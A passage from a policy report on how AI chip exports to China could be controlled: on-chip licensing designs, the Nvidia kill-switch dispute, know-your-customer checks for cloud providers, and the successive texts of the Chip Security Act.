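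A fixed pod needs no renewals, but it would keep working if smuggled. That might be acceptable if the goal is to prevent large training runs. Fixed pods are less useful for limiting the total computing power available to Chinese companies, which need chips to run models as well as to train them. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that developers are getting better at training over slow connections, and that a few tampered devices could pass updates between pods. A pod that accepts no new members also can't replace broken chips.

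**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG)** is a design that Petrie and colleagues developed in a report for the British research agency ARIA. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

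FlexHEG could enforce narrower rules than offline licensing. For example, it could require a license only for training runs above a certain size. It could also prove to an outsider that a model was trained with less than a stated amount of computing, without revealing the model. Whoever controls the rules could change them through firmware updates, and the device could block a chip whose owner skipped a required update.

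This design is the most versatile and probably the hardest to build. Its designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. As a shortcut, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which might let other companies supply it without a redesign of the AI chip.

### What exists so far

Commercial products such as Intel's show that hardware can require a license. But a smuggling ring is more likely than Intel's customers to attack a chip with laboratory equipment, and most licensing hardware meant to withstand such attacks exists only as designs.

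*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no functional prototypes. But some of the parts exist. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic to other chips, according to a RAND analysis that the survey describes. Engineers could add logic that compares those counts with the limits in a license, but they would also have to stop the owner from tampering with the counters.

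In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise described the enforcement proposals as mostly policy ideas that engineers can't yet build. It proposed hardware that can slow a chip by varying amounts instead of just switching it on or off. But the hardware is meant to contain a dangerous AI model running on an authorized owner's chips, so it doesn't address smuggling.

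Some experimental methods measure how much a chip is being used but can't limit its use. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tested ways to infer how busy a GPU is by giving it set tasks and measuring its speed and available memory. These tests don't rely on trusted hardware in the GPU. They might reveal that a supposedly idle chip was working, but somebody else would have to stop it.

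### What the issuer would learn

The issuer can ask license applicants for the owner's name, the chip's location and what it will be used for, but the chip doesn't confirm the answers. If the issuer requires an attestation before each renewal, it learns that a particular chip has used its allowance, and so roughly how much the chip has run, but not where. A shell company in Malaysia could therefore apply for licenses and email them to whoever has the chips in Shenzhen.

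Licensing becomes more useful once somebody finds that chips are missing, for example through an inspection or a failed ping. The issuer can then refuse to renew their licenses, and the chips will stop when their allowances and any stored licenses run out. This would make smuggled chips less valuable even if nobody recovered them. FlexHEG could also link the two methods directly by restricting any chip that didn't get a quick enough reply from a trusted landmark. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes chips that disable themselves after an unauthorized move, but as a supplement to export controls, not as perfect security.

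Licensing reveals much less about people who rent chips. In the earlier example of the Danish weather service, the Singapore firm that owns the server would hold the licenses. If the Danes gave away their password, the licenses would remain valid and the meters would count ticks as before.

FlexHEG could reveal more about the computation, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't verify who really benefits from it. It also couldn't show what people do with the results. A search for security holes in software can look the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. An issuer could require the Singapore firm to name its customers before each renewal, but the names would come from the firm's own records and be only as reliable as its customer checks.

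### The kill-switch dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. In a statement translated by TRT World, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. It named no experts and described no tests. It also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, thus using proposals for future chips in its case against one already on sale.

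The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The H20 was then the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. The US later allowed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

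Within a week of the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also criticized American proposals for such controls. He argued that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. His main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' trust. Reber rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone because that feature is optional and the phone's owner controls it.

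Some of these arguments don't apply well to licensing. Reber objects to secret backdoors, but a government could publish a licensing requirement and tell buyers about it. A license also doesn't have to give its issuer access to the data on a chip. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep smuggled chips running, but couldn't use the key to turn off other people's chips.

Reber's warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips that depended on it would eventually stop working. A government could also refuse to renew licenses for political reasons. Petrie and colleagues themselves call a license requirement for general use "effectively a remote off-switch" and acknowledge that a global system of such controls could be abused.

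They and other supporters suggest ways to limit the issuer's power. CNAS would apply the licensing requirement mainly to data-center AI chips, which would leave out most of the medical scanners and game consoles that Reber lists among the uses of Nvidia's products. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline of permitted uses, so that a chip without a license could still do small jobs or run approved models. But if the baseline had a loophole, nobody could reliably make owners install the fix.

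Outside experts could also audit the hardware. The FlexHEG plan is to publish the full design and let the experts take sample devices apart to check that the devices match it. Petrie and Aarne note that controls spread throughout a chip are harder for attackers to disable but also harder for outsiders to inspect.

Finally, several parties could share control. If three organizations each held a key and a license needed two signatures, no single organization could shut off a chip or keep one running, and a thief would have to steal two keys. The choice of organizations matters as much as the cryptography. FlexHEG's designers imagine rival states jointly enforcing an agreement. But for export controls aimed at China, the US would have little reason to give China a key, and keys held only by the US and its allies would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer. The Chip Security Act, proposed in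 Congress, would require location verification but bar the government from requiring kill switches.

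## How does a cloud provider establish who its customer is?

A compute provider is in a better position to find out who rents a chip than anyone relying on a ping or an on-chip license, neither of which identifies the renter. The provider signs a contract with the customer and sends the bills. To prevent money laundering, US law already requires banks to identify their customers, find out who owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting these rules to companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power.

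### Checking one large order

Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur asks a cloud company for 4,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, to train a model for Southeast Asian languages. Nobody places an order like this with a credit card on a website. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually have to request thousands of chips in advance and negotiate with a sales team, which gives the provider time to investigate. A thorough check, based mostly on their list of possible requirements, would go like this:

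1. The start-up supplies its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and names its directors and senior managers. The provider compares these with the government's company register.
2. The provider identifies the *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It collects their names, nationalities, dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers.
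3. The provider follows the chain of companies that own the start-up to the *ultimate parent*, the company at the top.
4. The provider searches for all these names and addresses on government lists. The main American ones are the Treasury Department's sanctions list and BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally need a license to receive controlled US goods.
5. The provider finds out which account will pay the bill and where the money comes from.
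6. The start-up explains what it will use the chips for and whether it will let anyone else use them.
7. The provider repeats the relevant checks if the order grows, the owners change or the use doesn't match the explanation.

The beneficial owner and the ultimate parent can be in different countries. If the start-up belongs to a Singapore holding company owned by a company in Shenzhen, its ultimate parent is Chinese, even if the Shenzhen company's only shareholder is a Canadian living in Vancouver. The parent's location matters because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule can require a license to use advanced chips in a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent.

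Owners can also be hard to identify when nobody is trying to hide. Egan and Heim use a Treasury definition that counts someone as a beneficial owner if they hold at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it. Five investors with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, so the provider would have to work out from board seats and shareholder agreements whether any of them has substantial control.

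Searching the lists is easy, but it mainly catches listed companies that order under their own names. A company founded last month won't be on any list, so its address and directors may reveal more than its name. The provider should also ask why if an unrelated trading firm in Hong Kong offers to pay the new company's bill. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer who can't explain its funding might lose access.

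The customer's stated use is the hardest part to check. The provider can judge whether it is plausible. For example, a company with six employees and no AI researchers probably doesn't need 4,000 accelerators. But to confirm the use, the provider would have to know what the customer is running on the chips.

### What the provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed providers to find out what information the providers already have. The table simplifies their findings.

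| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Almost impossible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Sometimes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
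| Code, training data and model settings | Normally no | The provider can't normally inspect it |

The billing records are enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Running nonstop for 90 days, the start-up's 4,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or twice that in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Real training runs achieve much less because chips spend time waiting for data. So without looking at any code, the provider can be sure that this rental alone can't produce a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

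Operating data can suggest what kind of work the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run at the time to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. A company serving a finished model to the public would have much more outside traffic, which would rise and fall with demand.

Researchers have trained software to recognize such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, it was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs. The researchers had run most of the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, so the software might do worse in a commercial data center. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it must report, and the software misjudges 5%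 of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs. That many false flags would be tolerable if the provider only phoned the customers involved, but not if it accused them of wrongdoing.

A customer can also try to disguise its workload, for example by using an unusual number format or leaving chips idle. This wastes money, which might be enough to discourage it on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Honest customers' usage patterns also change whenever they adopt new training methods, so providers would have to keep updating the software.

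A provider sees less when it rents out whole machines, known as *bare-metal* rental, because it loses its usual way of measuring how busy the chips and their memory are. It still controls the network and can measure traffic between machines and the power they draw. Customers with the largest AI jobs generally have machines to themselves, so this limit may apply to the machines that matter most to a regulator.

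Operating data would not show whether the Danes in the earlier example were modeling storms or missiles. To find out, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data, which its contracts normally forbid and confidential computing can make technically impossible. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology could eventually let a customer prove a specific fact, such as which dataset it used, without showing the provider anything else. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

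The provider has a better chance of noticing if the Danes share their password. It records the internet addresses people log in from, and a sudden series of logins from Shenzhen would give it reason to ask questions. But a user there could easily log in through a proxy in Copenhagen.

### Proposals that spare small customers

Investigating everyone who rents a chip for a few hours would be expensive and intrusive, so Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers whose total use passes a threshold. They would initially set the threshold around the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the few companies affected could afford to comply.

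A provider can't always know a customer's total use in advance, so it would keep a running count and issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the check, the provider would cut off its access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less or far more computing than a frontier developer.

They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, citing estimates that the computing used for training was doubling every six to 12 months. If that continued, the largest training runs would now use roughly 10 to 80 times as much computing as in late 2023, and an unchanged threshold would cover many companies far from the frontier. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing.

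One purpose of the scheme was to close a gap in the export controls. In 2023, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent one legally. A bill in Congress would have banned this, but Egan and Heim preferred to require a license only when a company on the Entity List wanted to rent more than the threshold amount. They argued that a ban would drive customers to other countries' providers. They also thought renting was less risky than exporting, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a shipped chip.

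The threshold suits concerns about frontier models better than concerns about weapons. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller models already raised worries about chemical and biological weapons, and their scheme wouldn't cover those models. The scheme also wouldn't limit the total computing power available to Chinese companies if many of them each rented a moderate amount.

Heim and colleagues extended the idea from identifying customers to helping enforce AI regulation generally, and gave providers four roles. As *securers*, providers protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they record how much computing each customer used, so that investigators can trace a harmful model after an incident. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and compare what customers declare with what the machines appear to be doing. As *enforcers*, they slow or cut off customers who break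 the rules, for example by refusing to start a large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government.

These roles would apply to American customers as well as foreign ones, but only to those using enough computing to develop or run frontier models. They wouldn't apply to services that only give customers access to a finished model, because those customers don't control the hardware.

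A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. Bank customers have done something similar. After the US made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Heim and colleagues think splitting a training run would be difficult because each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, the developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster available. This argument is weaker for a model that only slightly exceeds the threshold, because its training could be split between two providers.

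Providers could detect splitting by comparing customer lists, although US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. It would work only if both companies had recorded the same name for the customer or identified the same owner.

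Some companies, such as Google, develop AI models in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues warn that these companies have little reason to report themselves, and suggest outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

The US government came closest to a general customer-verification rule in January 2024, when BIS proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was mainly aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can find out who they are. In January 2021, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to address this problem. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

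The proposal covered American companies that offer *infrastructure as a service*, which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It applied to whole machines, shares of machines and free trials. It had no minimum size and wasn't limited to AI chips, so small web hosts would have had to comply as well as Amazon. It did not cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries, but foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks to do business with an American provider.

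Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program. At a minimum, the provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to access the account. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, using the 25% test. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

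The provider would verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but it would have to collect enough information from everyone to tell who was foreign. It could choose its own methods, using documents or other evidence, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program would also have to include rules for when to refuse or close an account because it couldn't verify the customer. The provider would keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify its program to the department every year. A provider with a good enough program for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from reporting AI training.

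A provider would have to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. It would identify the customer and its owners, and give the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft. The duty could arise even without an ordinary sale. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.

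BIS planned to define these models later by their technical features. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that, without narrow limits, the definition could include any sufficiently large model.

Commenters had already raised many of the other objections in 2021, when the department asked for advice before drafting the rule and received 21 comments. Some said that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. Others worried about the cost, European privacy law and losing customers to foreign competitors. BIS responded by letting providers design their own programs and apply for exemptions. These changes addressed the cost better than the evasion, since a hacker with a stolen identity could still lead a provider to a reasonable but false belief about who the customer was. Heim and colleagues, who wanted checks only on the largest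 AI customers, noted that critics had called the plan to verify all foreign customers ineffective, intrusive and bad for American competitiveness.

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI training reports. Trump's own 2021 order, the legal basis for the identity checks, remained in place. It is unclear whether BIS intends to finalize the identity checks. Its November 2026 rule instead used export controls on the chips in a data center.

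### Warning signs in the May 2025 guidance

BIS guidance published on May 13, 2025 told companies what to look for but did not prescribe a full identity check. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, a company might therefore need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if the company knew that a model trained on them would be used for such a purpose.

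"Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is very likely, and a company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. So the guidance listed warning signs. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* gives these examples:

- The customer never bought advanced chips before October 2022.
- The customer is vague or evasive about where it is based or who its ultimate parent is.
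- The customer has no apparent need for so much computing power.
- The customer's address resembles that of a company on a restricted list.

A buyer that appeared only after the chip controls began in October 2022 might be a front for a company the controls had cut off. But ChatGPT's release the following month also led many honest companies to enter the AI business. The Kuala Lumpur start-up would probably trigger this warning just by being new. Evasiveness about a parent company is a stronger warning sign, because an honest customer can usually show who its parent is with a few documents.

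A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that these documents aren't official rules, but show that BIS will scrutinize cloud providers and other companies whether or not they are American. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) explains that BIS warned in the guidance that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for helping to train Chinese AI models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the company hadn't broken any rules. Being put on the list could be worse than a fine for a data center that depends on American chips.

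### Shell companies, privacy and laxer providers

A determined customer can pass many of these checks by setting up a *shell company*, which has legal papers but little or no real business. Its incorporation certificate may be genuine, and a hired director can supply a real passport. Kondi's study of Megaspeed, described earlier, shows how much work it can take to trace a chain of owners even after journalists have identified the company. Heim and colleagues add that AI is making it easier to fake identity documents convincingly, and perhaps business records too.

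Egan and Heim's main answer is that very large customers are few enough to investigate individually. Banks commission intelligence reports on risky clients and their owners, and a cloud company could do the same for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could also make spot checks. They had hoped for help from a US rule, due to start in 2024, that required companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

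Even a false identity can help investigators later. If they discover that the start-up was a front, they can search other providers' files for the bank account, director and internet addresses recorded in its file. This doesn't stop the first customer who cheats, but it makes the same people and accounts harder to use again.

Checks also depend on the provider's willingness to do them, and a provider loses money when it turns away a large customer. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose large penalties from the start, and they suggest paying whistleblowers.

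The privacy objection is strongest against schemes like the 2024 proposal, which would have collected personal information from every customer of an American cloud company. A high threshold avoids most of this problem because the customers above it are companies, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. But foreign companies may not want the US government to know how much computing they use or when they are training a new model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records themselves and report only suspected violations. For customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US.

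Customers who dislike the checks can go to a provider in a country that doesn't require them. American companies would then lose business, and the US government would know less than before. Egan and Heim thought American providers had enough of the market for a US scheme to matter on its own at first, but not indefinitely. They propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them.

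Countries have less reason to cooperate on customer checks than on fighting terrorist financing, because a government might use light regulation to attract data centers. Heim and colleagues therefore discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt the checks, though they warn that this could damage the US chip industry. The restriction could work while those countries have no good alternative to American chips.

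## What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress has concentrated on the chips rather than on cloud companies' customers. Its main proposal for checking where chips are, the Chip Security Act, was still a bill as of December 9, 2026. It would order the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Under the text that a House committee approved, that mechanism could be an inspector checking serial numbers against a list, rather than a device inside the chip.

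### From a separate bill to the defense bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, on May 15, 2025, with three other Republicans and four Democrats. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. A draft substitute for the House bill, dated July 15, 2025, rewrote much of Huizenga's text. Huizenga also drafted the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which would have added the Act to that year's defense bill, but the amendment did not become law.

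The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the result as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them.

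Supporters then returned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China, Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Huizenga's new proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins by requiring Commerce to study possible mechanisms, starting on the day of enactment, and report to Congress.

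*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement.

The latest U.S. House text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. According to a story about that text by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Commerce would also have to refuse all licenses to export the most advanced chips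 to companies in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

These provisions limit sales. RIA Novosti doesn't mention the Chip Security Act, but that proves little, since a short news story can leave out most of a very long bill. The leaders made their agreement before the House published the text, so the agreement doesn't settle whether the text includes the Act, or which version. Such agreements can also fail. Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to get a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense package.

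### How the text changed

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, quotes the main requirements of the committee's text and compares them with the original bill. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates what bills would cost, also describes the Act as it stood after the committee's vote.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Chips and computers under four export-control codes | The same codes, which Commerce could narrow to products marketed for AI data centers | Advanced AI chips, in the Congressional Budget Office's description |
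| Mechanisms that count | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | On-site audits, company certifications, pings, or others that Commerce accepts | On-site audits, company attestations or pings, among others |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including signs of tampering |
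| Study of better mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring better mechanisms | Mandatory within two years of the study, if Commerce finds them appropriate | The same | Optional, within two years of the study |
| Limits on Commerce | Techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" | The same, and the Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches | Techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" |

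The codes in the first row are Export Control Classification Numbers, which BIS uses to sort controlled goods. Code 3A090 covers powerful AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The other two, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, cover equally powerful chips and computers that also fall under older entries in the control list. Because the definition is based on codes, it doesn't depend on who designed the chip.

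Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce could exempt products that companies don't market for AI data centers, such as a gaming card powerful enough to fall under one of the codes. The draft also exempts foundries that only make other companies' designs, so TSMC would not be responsible for an Nvidia chip.

### Audits and certificates count too

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Bill Huizenga's office describes the bill as requiring chip manufacturers to adopt technical security measures. Both descriptions suggest more than the committee's text requires. Commerce would have to choose a mechanism, but it could choose one that doesn't involve the chip at all. The July 2025 draft has four options:

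- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location
- periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the US, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can verify a chip's location with "significant confidence".

The committee kept the audit option in nearly the same words. Rehman says Commerce would decide which option applies, and that one would be enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) likewise lists inspections, company attestations and ping signals as alternatives, and describes pings as the toughest.

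The certification option would favor American companies. Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each install 10,000 Nvidia chips in Johor. Under the July draft, the American company could periodically certify that its chips were all there, if Commerce found that it had continuous and secure control of them. The Malaysian company would need audits, pings or some other approved method. Neither company would necessarily have to modify the chips.

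The wording of the main requirement changed to fit these options. The May bill required chips to be "outfitted with" a mechanism before export. That wording works for firmware but not for an audit, since nobody can audit a Malaysian data center before the chips arrive. The July draft replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", and the committee dropped the word "before". As a result, it is less clear whether Commerce could apply the requirement to chips already abroad.

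### "Feasible and appropriate"

The committee's text would give Commerce a year to require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Commerce would have to do this "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

Because of that date, Commerce must choose from the techniques that exist when the Act becomes law. If the president signed it in late December 2026, the requirement would be due by late December 2027, but a technique that became feasible only in mid-2027 wouldn't qualify for the first round. Ping-based checks on GPUs that can already sign attestations would probably count as feasible, but Petrie's embedded off-switches probably wouldn't, because they exist only as a design.

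The wording also gives companies grounds to object. If Commerce proposed mandatory pings, chipmakers could argue that pings weren't feasible for some of their products. The Semiconductor Industry Association has already called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Commerce could then use audits instead, which are clearly feasible. Commerce has even more freedom to decide what is "appropriate", which could depend on cost, security or relations with the country where the chips are.

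The word "reliable" would make some feasible methods hard to justify, such as accepting a company's unsupported statement that its chips are in Singapore. The provisions Rehman quotes set no numerical standard, such as a maximum error in kilometers or a minimum share of chips to check, so Commerce's rule would largely determine how strict the Act is in practice.

### Reporting failed checks

Under the May bill and the July draft, a company with an export license would have to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, so a company that never checked for these problems would have little to report.

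The committee's version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted to a destination of concern. Suppose a server in Malaysia takes 40 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore because its internet connection is slow. The delay isn't evidence that the server has moved, so it probably wouldn't count as credible information under the July draft. But a server in China could also reply within that time, so the delay could lead to a report under the committee's version.

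Honest owners with slow connections could often fail strict checks in this way. The committee's text deals with this by requiring Commerce to allow a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism. The owner of the Malaysian server could use that time to repeat the test with a closer landmark. A smuggler could use the same time to prepare an excuse, so the length of the grace period would matter.

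### Later mechanisms and limits on Commerce

After the first requirement, Commerce would study whether to add better mechanisms. The May bill directed Commerce to consider ways to check what chips are computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could have led to workload checks or on-chip licensing. The July draft appears to remove both from the list, leaving Commerce to choose which methods to examine. It also adds incentives, such as faster license processing for chips with the improved mechanisms. Apparently by mistake, the draft makes the study due within two years but the report on its results due within one.

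The July draft also states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or weaken its cybersecurity. The Act doesn't direct Commerce to require location-checking hardware in the chip either. Commerce couldn't cite the Act as an order to require kill switches, but this language doesn't ban any of these features or remove any power Commerce may have under other laws.

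The draft would also let Commerce waive any of the Act's requirements if competing foreign chips undermined the Act's goals. Commerce would first have to try to control those chips through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It would then have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least seven days before the waiver.

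### Can owners prepare for an audit?

Rehman first objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or unannounced, which gives owners time to prepare. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Surprise visits alone might not have exposed the scheme, because dummy servers can stay in a warehouse all year.

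Rehman is right that the text doesn't require surprise visits, but it doesn't forbid them. Periodic visits can be unannounced, for example if inspectors come once every six months on a date only they know. Commerce could also argue that an audit isn't "reliable verification" unless inspectors choose the date and test the chips. But BIS now usually arranges visits with the company or the foreign government, so surprise inspections might require new agreements with host countries, or sales contracts that give auditors the right to enter.

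### Are the deadlines too long?

The second criticism is stronger for the later stages than for the first requirement. The July 2025 draft had already extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. But a year is the maximum, so Commerce could act sooner. A year is also reasonable for an agency that must consult three other departments, write a rule and give companies time to comply. The delay would still let more chips leave the country without a required check.

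The later mechanisms could take much longer. If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce could finish its study in December 2028 and wait until December 2030 to require anything new. The original bill would have allowed until December 2029. But the extra year may matter less than another change Rehman found. The committee replaced "shall" with "may", so Commerce could conclude that a better mechanism was appropriate and still never require it.

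### The chip's location, not the renter

The Act covers a chip's location but not who rents it. If the Danish weather service in the earlier example gave away its password, the server would still pass every check. An American cloud company could also truthfully certify that all its chips were in place without naming any customers.

Some provisions mention users. The July draft's reporting duty covers a chip that goes to a different user from the one in the license application, but the user in export paperwork is normally the company that receives the servers, not everyone who logs in to them. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, which Rehman thinks should be mandatory. The record would help investigators find out who was supposed to have a missing chip, but it wouldn't identify renters unless Commerce also demanded their names.

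The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defense bill, addresses remote use. According to Faisal, it includes language aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers.

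## What does the November 2026 remote-access rule require of data centers?

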